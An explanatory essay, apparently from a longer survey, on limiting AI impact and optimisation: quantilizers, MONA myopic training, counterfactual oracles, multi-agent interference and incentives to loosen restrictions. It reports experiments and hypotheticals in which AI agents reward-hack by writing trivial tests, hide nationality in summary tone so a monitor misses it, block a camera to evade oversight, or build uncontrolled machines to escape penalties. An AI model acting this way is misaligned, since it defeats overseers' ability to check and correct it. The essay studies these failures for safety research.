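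A capable agent could also avoid a penalty on its own power by building a second machine that it does not control. Naiff and Goel explain that AUP measures what the agent itself can achieve, so the second machine's abilities may not add to the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables does not have this gap, because it describes the world rather than the agent's abilities. They concede, however, that many low-impact AIs could still have a large impact together.

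## Quantilizers and myopic systems: limits on how hard an AI optimises

A reduced-impact AI still searches for the plan with the highest score, so it tends to find plans that exploit gaps in its penalty. Quantilizers and myopic systems weaken the search instead of trying to perfect the goal. A quantilizer picks one of the better ordinary actions rather than searching for the best possible one, and a myopic system ignores later rewards.

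### Why the best-scoring action can be the worst

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how a search can go wrong. A text generator answers a question with A 49 per cent of the time, B 49 per cent of the time and C 2 per cent of the time. The true quality of A is 0.9, of B 0.6 and of C 0.4. The reward is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature that C has a lot of, so A scores 0.62, B scores 0.48 and C, the worst answer, scores 0.64.

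Anyone who checked the reward on typical answers would think it worked, because it gives A a higher score than B, and C hardly ever appears. But a system that maximises the reward always answers C, the worst of the three.

A more powerful search can make such an error much more harmful. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites theoretical results suggesting that a near-maximal score is a bad sign. When resources are limited, a system that maximises only some of the things people care about can do unlimited damage to the rest. The best-scoring plans also tend to involve seeking power, as instrumental convergence suggests.

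### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer needs a base distribution, γ, which gives the probability of each ordinary action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests using the probability that a person would take the action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction *q* of the probability, and picks one of them at random. With *q* = 0.001, it could draw 10,000 actions from the base distribution, keep the ten best and choose one of those at random.

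When q is 1, the system simply imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser. The three answers above show what happens in between:

| q | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

Some selection helps because it removes B, but further selection hurts because C makes up a growing share of what remains. The builders can't use such a table to find the best q, because they don't know the true quality.

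Taylor's proposal is a precise version of an older idea called satisficing, which means accepting any action that scores well enough. A satisficer might build a maximiser, since that is a very effective way to score well enough. A quantilizer probably won't, as long as the people whose actions make up the base distribution rarely build one.

### The bound on harm

Let c(a) be the harm that action *a* would do, which is never below zero. The builders don't need to know what it is. The quantilizer picks an action from the top fraction with probability γ(a)/q and never picks one from outside it. (An action on the boundary falls somewhere between.) No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

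Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of an ordinary action. If an ordinary action has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe and q is 0.001, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in a million per action. The chance is that high only if all the dangerous actions score in the top thousandth. If danger is unrelated to the score, the chance stays at one in a billion.

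Taylor also proved that no other method gets more expected utility with the same guarantee. A system that picked some action more than 1/q times as often as people do could break the bound, because all the harm might lie in that one action. Ryan Carey's essay *When to use quantilization* explains that giving a maximiser extra points for ordinary behaviour isn't enough, because it would still tend to settle on the single action with the highest total, and nothing limits that action's hidden harm.

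The same cap limits how often a quantilizer succeeds at rare feats. If one ordinary action in a million achieves some feat, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 achieves it at most once in a thousand tries. For an even chance at a one-in-a-billion feat, q would have to be two in a billion or less, and the bound would then also allow an even chance of a one-in-a-billion catastrophe. Quantilizers therefore suit work that people sometimes do very well, but they are a poor way to get inventions far beyond human ability.

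### A safe base distribution

Nobody has the true distribution of human actions. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests that builders train an imitator they trust, such as a language model, and sample from it instead. But because its data is limited, the imitator has to assign some probability to things people would never do. Suppose people would cause a catastrophe once in a billion actions, but the imitator assigns this a probability of one in 100,000. With q = 0.001, the bound rises from one in a million to one in a hundred.

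Cohen and colleagues studied this problem in a closely related method that developers commonly use to train language models. The system maximises a reward but must stay close to an imitator, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the system is than the imitator to choose an action, averaged over the system's choices. A quantilizer's divergence is ln(1/q), or about 6.9 when q is 0.001.

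Cohen and colleagues prove that when something unprecedented but simple to describe happens, a system can get close to the maximum reward while diverging little from an ideal imitator. This holds however safe the imitated people are, because the imitator can't reliably predict what they would do in the new situation and gives simple behaviour relatively high probability. More training data reduces this problem extremely slowly. The theorem concerns an idealised predictor that nobody can build, so they also ran an experiment.

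In one experiment, one copy of the language model Mixtral played a teacher and another played a student. The teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and its divergence from the original model over the whole conversation was limited to either 10 or 20. The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then often said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned the teacher half a point each time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original teacher to the trained one 85 per cent of the time with the limit of 10 and 89 per cent with the limit of 20.

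A divergence of 10 corresponds to a quantilizer that picks from the top one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond with silence to a remark like "I didn't want to bother you". The imitator had made silence more likely than it is among people, and training exploited the difference.

One proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, which considers several plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability any of those models gives it. With the leftover probability, it asks a person for help. If one of the models is correct, an action that people would never take gets a probability of zero, which no amount of selection can raise. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator in practice.

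### Many actions, and ordinary disasters

The bound covers only one action. If a quantilizer takes a million actions, each with an independent one in a million chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent. If people took a million ordinary actions, the chance would be about 0.1 per cent. Risk adds up in the same way when many operators run quantilizers.

That calculation assumes that each action causes harm separately. If the harm comes from a combination, the factors multiply, so two actions that are each a thousand times more likely can make a harmful pair a million times more likely. Taylor imagined an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million trades it runs the file as a program. Each trade is ordinary, but together they could form the code of a dangerous AI.

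One solution is to treat the whole series as a single action and quantilize once, so that the bound of 1/q covers the entire plan. But the system then gains much less from its intelligence, because q = 0.001 allows about as much selection as ten yes-or-no choices across all million trades. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* describes an efficient way to quantilize multi-step decisions, but the method relies on the assumption that costs are independent.

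The bound also becomes useless if ordinary actions are dangerous. If one in a thousand ordinary actions could cause a catastrophe, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 might cause one every time it acts. That could be true in a nuclear crisis, for example, when normal government decisions carry a serious risk of war.

A less obvious problem is that ordinary actions may have large hidden benefits as well as hidden harms, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits that made up for them. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that the guarantee on overall performance needs an upper limit on these hidden benefits. If both hidden benefits and hidden harms are unlimited, only plain imitation has a guarantee. Carey thinks it is right to assume both are unlimited for an AI that acts freely in the world, and leaves open whether some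 narrower but important tasks meet the conditions for a guarantee.

### Quantilizers in practice

Carey tested the idea in three games with flawed rewards. A car that was supposed to reach a finish line earned points for being far to the right. A hopping robot earned points for leaning forward. A pinball player could raise its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Maximisers exploited the flaw in every game and did worse than quantilizers. But quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot game, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The quantilizers were small networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand human games, so they only approximated true quantilizers.

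GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But language-model developers use a close relative, best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes *N* answers and a second model picks the one it scores highest. An answer can be picked only if it is among those *N*, so no answer becomes more than *N* times as likely as it would be if the model wrote just one. The quantilizer has the same cap, with 1/q in place of *N*.

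The cap alone doesn't make the selection worthwhile. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports tests on school mathematics problems with up to 256 answers each. Selection with one scoring model raised the accuracy of Gemma, a small Google model, by 4.23 percentage points but lowered the accuracy of a small Llama model from Meta by 0.51 points. The loss appeared in all 100 repetitions.

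Training with a penalty for departing from the imitator's behaviour has a similar effect. In an example from *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), only the top 23 per cent of answers become more likely under a fairly strong penalty, falling to 5 per cent and then 1 per cent as the penalty weakens. Developers can therefore choose roughly how selective to make the system, but they still have to guess how far they can trust the reward.

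### How myopic training works

A quantilizer limits how hard a system optimises when choosing among actions, while a myopic design, such as an oracle with episodic reward, limits how far into the future the system's rewards extend. The harder problem is getting useful long-term work from an agent that is rewarded only for short-term results.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a solution from Google DeepMind. Its full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It changes reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward plus all the later rewards it leads to:

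r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

MONA credits it only with the immediate reward and an approval score *A*:

r₁ + A

An overseer, either a person or another AI, sets *A* by judging how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The agent's foresight therefore comes from the overseer's judgement rather than from later outcomes.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent uses one step to set up an undeserved reward at another. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer checks only that the tests are correct, and gives 0.9 to both a thorough set and a trivial one. The program later earns 0.7 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 1.6 for the thorough tests and 1.9 for the trivial ones, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, both sets earn 0.9, and the agent gains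 nothing by making its later work easier. This works even if the overseer doesn't notice the trick.

### The three MONA experiments

Farquhar and colleagues ran this coding test with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. They told it to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested its program only on an already sorted list, and the program returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, judged by separate tests that neither agent had seen.

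In the second experiment, an agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that income and expenses predicted the "correct" decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The agent scored 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

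The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, although a monitor checking its summaries for nationality found almost nothing. The ordinary agent had learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

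The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone instead. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training. Even so, the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden messages that a monitor misses.

The third experiment used a small gridworld with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole, but the episode ended as soon as the camera saw a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. MONA training also corrected an agent that had started out always blocking the camera, so it can remove this behaviour as well as prevent agents from learning it.

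The researchers designed each of these simple tests to contain a multi-step hack. The tests are good evidence that the mechanism works, but they don't show how often such hacks would arise in real work or how much MONA would reduce an AI's useful ability there.

### Approval that depends on results

The cheating came back in the loan experiment when Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the overseer's judgement by looking at how each action turned out. They gave the agent's summary to a separate, unchanging model and based approval on that model's decision. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the second model responded to it.

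Approval therefore has to depend on whether a plan looks good beforehand. Even a more expert overseer can make approval depend on results again. For example, if a prediction market set the approval, traders might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and so raise approval for a cheating summary.

### What myopia costs and what it leaves open

MONA agents can outperform people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. With perfect approval, it would do as well as possible. But it won't learn a strategy that its overseer can't recognise as good. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that top players first took for a blunder. A MONA agent would probably never learn that move, because no overseer would have approved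 it.

In Go this would be a pure loss, since the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is flawed, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and people may be unable to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for much stronger systems than those of 2025. They did not recommend it for the 2025 systems, whose misbehaviour they thought developers could still detect and correct. In the stronger systems, the loss of performance would also matter more to a developer with competitors.

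MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering a user or hard-coding the expected test answers into a program. The agent still has a reason to mislead its overseer about the current step. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge and too small to do unacceptable harm by itself. Nobody knows how small that is for a superintelligence.

Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. An agent might stumble on the first half of a hack because it looks good in the short term. A model might also have picked up long-term goals in earlier training and pursue them even though MONA never rewards them. Rubi and Johannes had a similar worry about oracles.

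Operators can loosen the limit by letting the agent count the next few rewards as well. In the gridworld, this tended to improve performance, especially when the overseer's judgement was poor, but agents that looked further ahead blocked the camera more often.

A myopic agent can still contribute to long plans if its overseer does the planning. The head of a ten-year drug programme could approve each experiment for what it adds to the programme, and the agent would do the work without being rewarded for the final result. The agent could help with a ten-year plan to seize power in the same way. MONA is meant to keep an agent's strategies within what its overseer understands and approves, so safety also depends on what the overseer wants.

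## How restricted systems interfere with one another

The proofs behind these designs cover one system at a time. Bengio and colleagues state the Scientist AI guarantee for a single Predictor and leave to future work whether it holds when several interact. For the counterfactual oracle, simple arithmetic gives a discouraging answer to the same question.

### Two counterfactual oracles

A counterfactual oracle earns reward only when an erasure event hides its answer, so it learns to predict a world in which nobody reads that answer. Suppose two companies run one each and ask about the same quantity *F*. Let E₁ and E₂ be the two erasure events. Both companies want to know what *F* would be if neither oracle influenced it:

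E(F | E₁, E₂)

But the first oracle's reward depends only on its own erasure, so its best answer is

E(F | E₁)

An erasure at the first company does not affect the second company's forecast, which people still read, so the first oracle predicts a world that its rival has already influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke derived these two expressions for an operator who responds to an erasure by asking a second oracle, and warned against doing this. An operator can follow that rule with its own machines but cannot control a competitor's.

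The difference disappears if forecasts don't affect the outcome. Two oracles can predict the same eclipse without disturbing each other. Company 20 in the profit experiment is another matter. It earns 6 if nobody sees a prediction and 4.2 + 0.6p after a published prediction *p*. Call the two oracles' answers *a* and *b*, and suppose first that each oracle takes it as certain that people will read the other's answer. Then

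a = 4.2 + 0.6b

b = 4.2 + 0.6a

The only solution is a = b = 10.5. This is the self-confirming prediction, which the counterfactual design was meant to avoid.

With independent erasures there is a small chance that both answers stay hidden and the company earns 6. If *c* is the chance that the other answer is hidden too, each oracle's answer *x* satisfies

x = 6c + (1 − c)(4.2 + 0.6x)

| Chance that the other answer is hidden too | What both oracles predict |
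|---|---|
| 1% | 10.4 |
| 10% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 7.3 |
| 90% | 6.2 |
| 100% | 6.0 |

At the 1 per cent erasure rate used earlier, the design achieves almost nothing.

This calculation is only an illustration, since Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a single oracle. It assumes that the operators ask both oracles at the same time, that the public reacts to either forecast alone as it did to the original, and that each oracle correctly predicts the other's answer. How the public reacts to two forecasts at once doesn't matter, because neither oracle earns a reward in that case.

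Ordinary training would lead to nearly the same forecasts even if the oracles did not predict each other, or model each other at all. Suppose both networks start by predicting 6. In most of each network's training cases, people have read the other's forecast of 6 and the company has earned 7.8, so both networks learn to predict 7.8. The company then earns about 8.9 in the next round and about 9.5 in the one after, and the forecasts rise towards 10.4.

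The forecasts settle because each passes on only 60 per cent of any change in the other. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022) gives a general model in which several predictors jointly shape the data they are all trying to predict, and covers outcomes from global stability to chaos. Predictors can also affect each other when they answer different questions. A harvest forecast can change what farmers plant, and so change the food price that another oracle is predicting.

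Systems that take account of their own influence face a different difficulty when another system forecasts the same event. For Heitzig's start-up founder, a forecast of 10, 80 or 90 per cent would come true if an oracle announced it. If one company's rule selects 10 and another's selects 90, the founder reads both forecasts and at most one can be right, even if each rule was fixed in advance and open to audit. Heitzig's proposal to report a range also depends on what other oracles do, because the range is built up from what would happen if the oracle said nothing. Once another oracle has spoken, the founder has a forecast even if this one stays silent.

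Using several predictors can also help, as in Hudson's competitive scoring, but only within one company or between companies that have agreed to joint scoring.

### Overlapping prediction horizons

A more speculative worry concerns the prediction horizon, the stretch of future time that an oracle's answer covers. It came up when *Contest* (Armstrong, 2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle. Instead of a question, a participant using the name cousin_it submitted an argument that oracles able to give long answers are dangerous and that nobody should use them.

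Suppose an operator asks an oracle on Monday what some figure will be on Wednesday. The oracle predicts what the figure would be if nobody read its answer. If an unsafe AI built elsewhere would gain control on Tuesday in that case, it would partly determine Wednesday's figure. An accurate prediction would therefore give that AI some influence over the people who read it on Monday.

A second oracle can carry the influence further back in time. If its operator asks it on Sunday about Tuesday, its forecast depends on what people do on Monday, which depends on what the first oracle told them. The second oracle's erasure hides its own answer but leaves the first oracle's in use, as in the company example. The chain can continue as long as the oracles' horizons keep overlapping, and cousin_it thought it might stretch across decades. Shorter answers carry less of this influence, but still some.

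cousin_it added that the danger grows if people rely on oracles to make AI safe. The predictions describe a world in which the oracle stayed silent, and a safety project that depends on the oracle's help is more likely to fail there.

As a precaution, cousin_it suggested using only oracles with short horizons, and never using one during a period that another oracle is predicting. cousin_it noted that this "requires worldwide coordination". Following the rule also protects only people at earlier times, so people today are safe only if operators keep following it in the future, when longer horizons will still be tempting.

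Wei Dai, another participant, raised two objections. First, the unsafe AI would have to give something up in its own world to gain something in a world where people read the answer, and the two worlds never interact. Decision theorists study this choice in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, asks for $100, explaining that on heads it would have paid $10,000 to anyone it expected to hand over the $100. Paying is rational under some theories of rational choice but not others, so it is uncertain whether an unsafe AI would make the sacrifice. Wei Dai also thought it too sweeping to say that nobody should use such oracles, because using them might be the best option in some circumstances. cousin_it agreed with both points.

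Elsewhere in the discussion, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected, much as Rubi and Johannes do, that a trained system may not behave in the way that earns it the most reward. He expected developers to simply keep the model that had best predicted past data.

That objection is strong against the idea that an oracle would slant its answers to please some future AI, but weaker against plain dependence between predictions, which needs no motive, as the company example illustrates. Even so, dependence across horizons requires an oracle that can predict in detail what a machine that doesn't yet exist will do. An oracle trained on ordinary weeks would probably predict another ordinary week, though a superintelligent one might be able to make the necessary forecast. The company calculation is therefore much better evidence of interference than the argument about horizons.

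### Which precautions need every operator

One proposed precaution is joint erasure, in which a single random event hides the answers of all the oracles that could influence the outcome. In the table above, this raises the chance in the first column to 100 per cent, and the oracles predict 6 again. The operators would need a shared random signal. If they drew their erasures separately and rewarded the oracles only when both answers were hidden, one question in 10,000 would count. A thousand training cases would take ten million questions, compared with 100,000 for a single oracle. In the 2019 discussion, a participant called evhub ran into the same shortage of rewards with a related scheme.

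Joint erasure works only if nearly every influential forecaster takes part. Suppose a hundred operators join, but one widely read forecaster stays out and publishes a prediction that company 20 will earn 10.5. The company then earns 10.5 even when all the other oracles' predictions are erased, so they all learn to predict 10.5. A forecaster with few readers would do less damage.

Shortening the horizon is the only one of these precautions that an operator can usefully adopt alone. If other oracles publish 24 relevant answers a day at random times, a three-month horizon contains about 2,200 of them, while a five-minute horizon has about a 92 per cent chance of containing none. A five-minute horizon also gives an unsafe AI very little time to take control and affect the result. But the operator can no longer ask most of the questions worth asking, and other people's long-range oracles may still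 have influenced events inside those five minutes. Everyone would have to shorten their horizons to remove that influence too.

Operators could also agree on a date that no oracle's prediction horizon may cross. If the date were 1 January, an oracle consulted in November could predict December but not February, and no chain of predictions could pass it information from after the date. If even one oracle's horizon crossed the date, information could pass back again. The rule also would not protect against an unsafe AI that appears before the date.

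The remaining proposal is to stop using oracles for a while after an erasure. Armstrong included a mild form of this in a sample question about Google's share price a month ahead. If an erasure hid the answer, the programmers would not ask any oracle the question for a month. A stronger form would stop all use of oracles until after the date the erased prediction was about. cousin_it eventually accepted that this would break the chain and called it a big improvement, though an unsafe AI that arose by itself during the pause could still influence the one erased prediction.

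If many people used oracles, a worldwide halt after each erasure would leave little time to use them. Suppose operators together ask 100 questions a day, each with a 30-day horizon and a 1 per cent chance of erasure. On average, they would get one day of use before an erasure stopped everyone for 30 days. Cutting the erasure rate to one in 10,000 would give them about 100 days of use between halts, but their oracles would learn a hundred times more slowly per question. An operator who kept answering during a halt would have no competitors and would spoil everyone else's training data.

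All these rules are easier to state than to check, because an operator would first have to know who else was running an oracle.

### Small effects that add up

Outputs that are harmless individually can also interfere when combined. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine builders who are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe. Five bits allow 32 answers, few enough for people to inspect them all. If a question has 1,024 possible answers, the builders might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. They would then receive one of 1,024 possible pairs, although they have approved only the 32 individual messages.

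A single operator can settle the first answer before asking for the second. Two companies that publish short answers in the same week have no procedure for doing this, and neither has a reason to check its answers together with the other's.

Scientist AI's guardrail has a similar gap. Suppose it lets an answer multiply the odds of some harm by up to 1.5, and ten companies' Predictors each release one answer that multiplies the odds by 1.4. If the effects are independent, the odds rise about 29-fold, and a 1 per cent chance of harm becomes about 23 per cent. Giving each Predictor the other nine answers would not help, because each guardrail measures only the increase from its own Predictor's answer.

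People may want the small effects of reduced-impact AIs to combine. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, a single reduced-impact AI would refuse to deflect an asteroid, so the builders use two, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at it. Alice supplies the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one.

Alice and Bob each have a small chance of failing to switch on, and Alice's goal and impact penalty are calculated only over the worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds nobody supplies the vertical coordinate, so the laser misses whatever Alice does. Giving the correct horizontal coordinate therefore has almost no impact by her measure, so she gives it. Bob reasons the same way and gives the vertical coordinate. Because both are running, the laser hits the asteroid.

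The arrangement still discourages either AI from doing harm by itself. If Alice hid something dangerous in her coordinate, it would also be dangerous in the worlds without Bob, so she would incur the penalty. The arrangement fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other, since each would have to act as though the other were off while watching it work. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become unpredictable in that case.

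The same arithmetic applies to combinations that nobody planned. To prevent many low-impact AIs from having a large joint impact, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the others. They call this a patch, and remark that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may be before the idea is safe. The asteroid case suggests why this patch may be incomplete. Indifference removes the AIs' reason to work together, but neither AI is penalized for a harm that occurs only when both are running.

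*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) considers warehouse robots that carry shelves along a narrow corridor. One robot leaves room for people to pass, but several together block the way. If three robots are in the corridor and any two would block it, removing one would still leave it blocked. If each robot measures its impact by comparing the world with and without itself, each calculates that it has no impact, and the corridor stays blocked.

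Rustagi and Saisubramanian's solution is a central monitor. The robots first plan their routes separately. The monitor then works out the penalty for all the plans together and divides it according to how much each robot could have reduced it by acting differently. The robots plan again with their share of the penalty included. Before it divides the bill, the formula gives each robot a score of

b = ½ × (R* + ε + R − R_min)

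where R is the joint penalty, R* is the largest joint penalty possible, R_min is the lowest this robot could have achieved by itself, and ε is a tiny constant. Each robot pays a share of R in proportion to its score. In the blocked corridor no robot could have lowered the penalty alone, so the scores are equal and each pays a third. If there were only two robots, with R and R* both at 10, and the first could have cut the penalty to 2 while the second could have done nothing, they would pay about 6.4 and 3.6.

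Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in simulation and on small wheeled robots making indoor deliveries. It reduced side effects by changing the plans of only some of the robots. It works because the monitor can observe every robot and has a model of the harm. A warehouse owner can install such a monitor, but rival companies or governments would have to agree on who ran it and give it information about their systems.

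### Risk summed across operators

Risks also add up when the systems don't interact. In the earlier example, a quantilizer that picks from the top thousandth of ordinary actions had at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each time it acted. If 1,000 operators each take 1,000 such actions, each runs a risk of at most 0.1 per cent, which may look acceptable to that operator. But together they take a million actions, so if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as high as 63 per cent, the same as for one system taking a million actions.

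To bring the worldwide figure down to about 1 per cent, every operator would have to choose from the top tenth of ordinary actions instead of the top thousandth, and would lose much of the benefit of selection. One operator that ignored the agreement and chose from the top millionth could push the figure back above 60 per cent with its own 1,000 actions. These figures are for the worst case, in which the dangerous actions all have very high scores, and nobody knows whether they do.

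The risks from different quantilizers may not be independent, especially if many operators build on the same imitator and share its mistakes. MIRI's announcement of the quantilizer paper uses the example of a trading system whose goals don't include avoiding a market crash. A crash usually takes many sellers, and a thousand quantilizers reacting to the same news could be those sellers, even if each one made a trade that a person might have made. The bound in *When to use quantilization* does not cover a harm that depends on what other operators do.

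### Interference between systems in use now

Some of this theory applies directly to AI agents that companies already sell. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) models such an agent as a language model connected to a computer that runs the programs the model requests. The paper defines an agent as unsafe if it ever requests a dangerous program. It proves that no general method can decide whether any given agent is safe. Limiting memory and running time makes the question decidable, but it is still computationally intractable in general.

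They also conclude that agents which are provably safe alone can be unsafe as a group. For example, one agent might only write files and never run anything, while another only runs the files in a certain folder. The second agent does no harm while those files are harmless, but if the first agent writes to that folder, the second's safety depends on what the first one writes. Certifying agents one by one therefore can't guarantee the safety of every group. The result doesn't show how often groups are unsafe, and a company can still test the particular agents it intends to combine.

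Counterfactual oracles are still a proposal, and ordinary forecasting systems don't hide a random sample of their answers, but the dependence between systems that would spoil counterfactual oracles is common. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of several banks that each train a model to predict which borrowers will default. The models influence who later applies for loans, so each bank learns from data that its rivals have helped to shape. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, add that a customer whom a model rates as risky may have to pay more interest, which makes a default more likely. If that customer also borrows from a second bank, that bank's loan becomes riskier too.

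Traffic is a simpler case. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation system that sends so many people leaving a concert down the fastest route that the route is no longer the fastest. Commuters often use several such apps, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the apps' recommendations together determine everyone's travel time.

Suppose 1,000 drivers leave a concert, half using one navigation app and half using another. The main road takes 25 minutes. A side road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. Each app counts only its own 500 users, calculates that the side road will take 20 minutes, and sends them all that way. With all 1,000 cars on it, the side road takes 30 minutes.

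The apps can correct this without any agreement, because they can measure the traffic and try again after the next concert. The number of cars they send down the side road will tend towards 750, at which point both routes take 25 minutes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* calls a state stable if no participant could do noticeably better by changing its own model, given the data that all the models produce together. An operator whose first mistake could be catastrophic would not have the chance to learn this way.

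Even where the apps can learn, stable forecasts don't give drivers the best result. If the apps sent only 375 cars down the side road, those drivers would take 17.5 minutes and the average journey would fall from 25 minutes to about 22. But each app would then have a reason to send more of its own users that way. To keep the average that low, the apps would need an agreement they both kept, or a road authority that could direct them both.

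## Why builders would loosen the restrictions

Each navigation app gains by sending a few more of its own users down the side road, even though drivers as a whole lose time. Owners of restricted AI systems may face a similar temptation to loosen the limits on their own machines. The argument that some of them would give in has four premises:

1. Restrictions make a system less useful to its owner.
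2. The owner can remove them cheaply.
3. Several groups can build such systems.
4. One unrestricted system may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

If all four are true, a sound design keeps the world safe only as long as every owner resists loosening its restrictions. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for making advanced AI safe, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) thought an oracle would be safer than a free-acting system for as long as it remained an oracle, and a useful step towards something better. But they did not consider oracles a solution by themselves, because an owner could turn one into an agent fairly easily and many owners would have reason to.

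### What a restriction costs its owner

Sotala and Yampolskiy expect that an AI free to act will serve its creators better than a confined one. Some of the experiments described earlier support this. For instance, Overman and Bayati's adjustable penalty prevented most hidden flaws only by removing most of the benefit of thorough repairs.

Keeping a person in charge also slows decisions. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process can never save more time than that step took. Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes ten minutes to review it. Removing the reviewer doubles the speed. If a better AI needs only six seconds, the decision still takes just over ten minutes with a reviewer, and removing the reviewer makes the process about 100 times as fast. So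 the owner gains more from removing the reviewer as the AI gets faster.

The check may also stop improving the results. Branwen's example is chess played by teams of people and programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a wrong click.

However, owners want some restrictions for their own benefit, such as those that stop an agent from deleting the company's backups. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI could be more capable than current systems, because its training makes it break its reasoning into separate claims, as a mathematician does in a proof. If so, companies would adopt it to make money. Wiblin doubted this, because if it were true, companies would already be investing heavily in the idea. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the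 mathematics, and that companies were too busy keeping up with one another to try a different approach. His reply partly supports the incentive argument, because he describes competition keeping companies from trying a safer design that might also be profitable.

A company acting in its own interest may also remove a limit when other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose removing the limit earns the company an extra $100 million a year but brings a 1 per cent yearly chance of a disaster that would cost the world $50 billion. The expected damage is $500 million a year. If the company is worth $2 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $20 million a year and it still expects to gain $80 million. These figures are invented, but they show why a company might drop limits that protect the wider public even if it keeps those that protect its customers.

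### Why tools tend to become agents

Branwen also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools, not just more useful. The short proof is that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool, and better wherever acting helps. Branwen concedes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

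The longer argument is that agents learn better than tools. A tool learns from whatever data people give it, much of which repeats what it already knows, whereas an agent can seek out the examples that would teach it most. If builders want a robot arm to grip an object, a record of random arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a tool would have little to learn from. An agent can try its best guess, see what happens and improve on it. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, but it went from professional to superhuman strength only by playing against itself.

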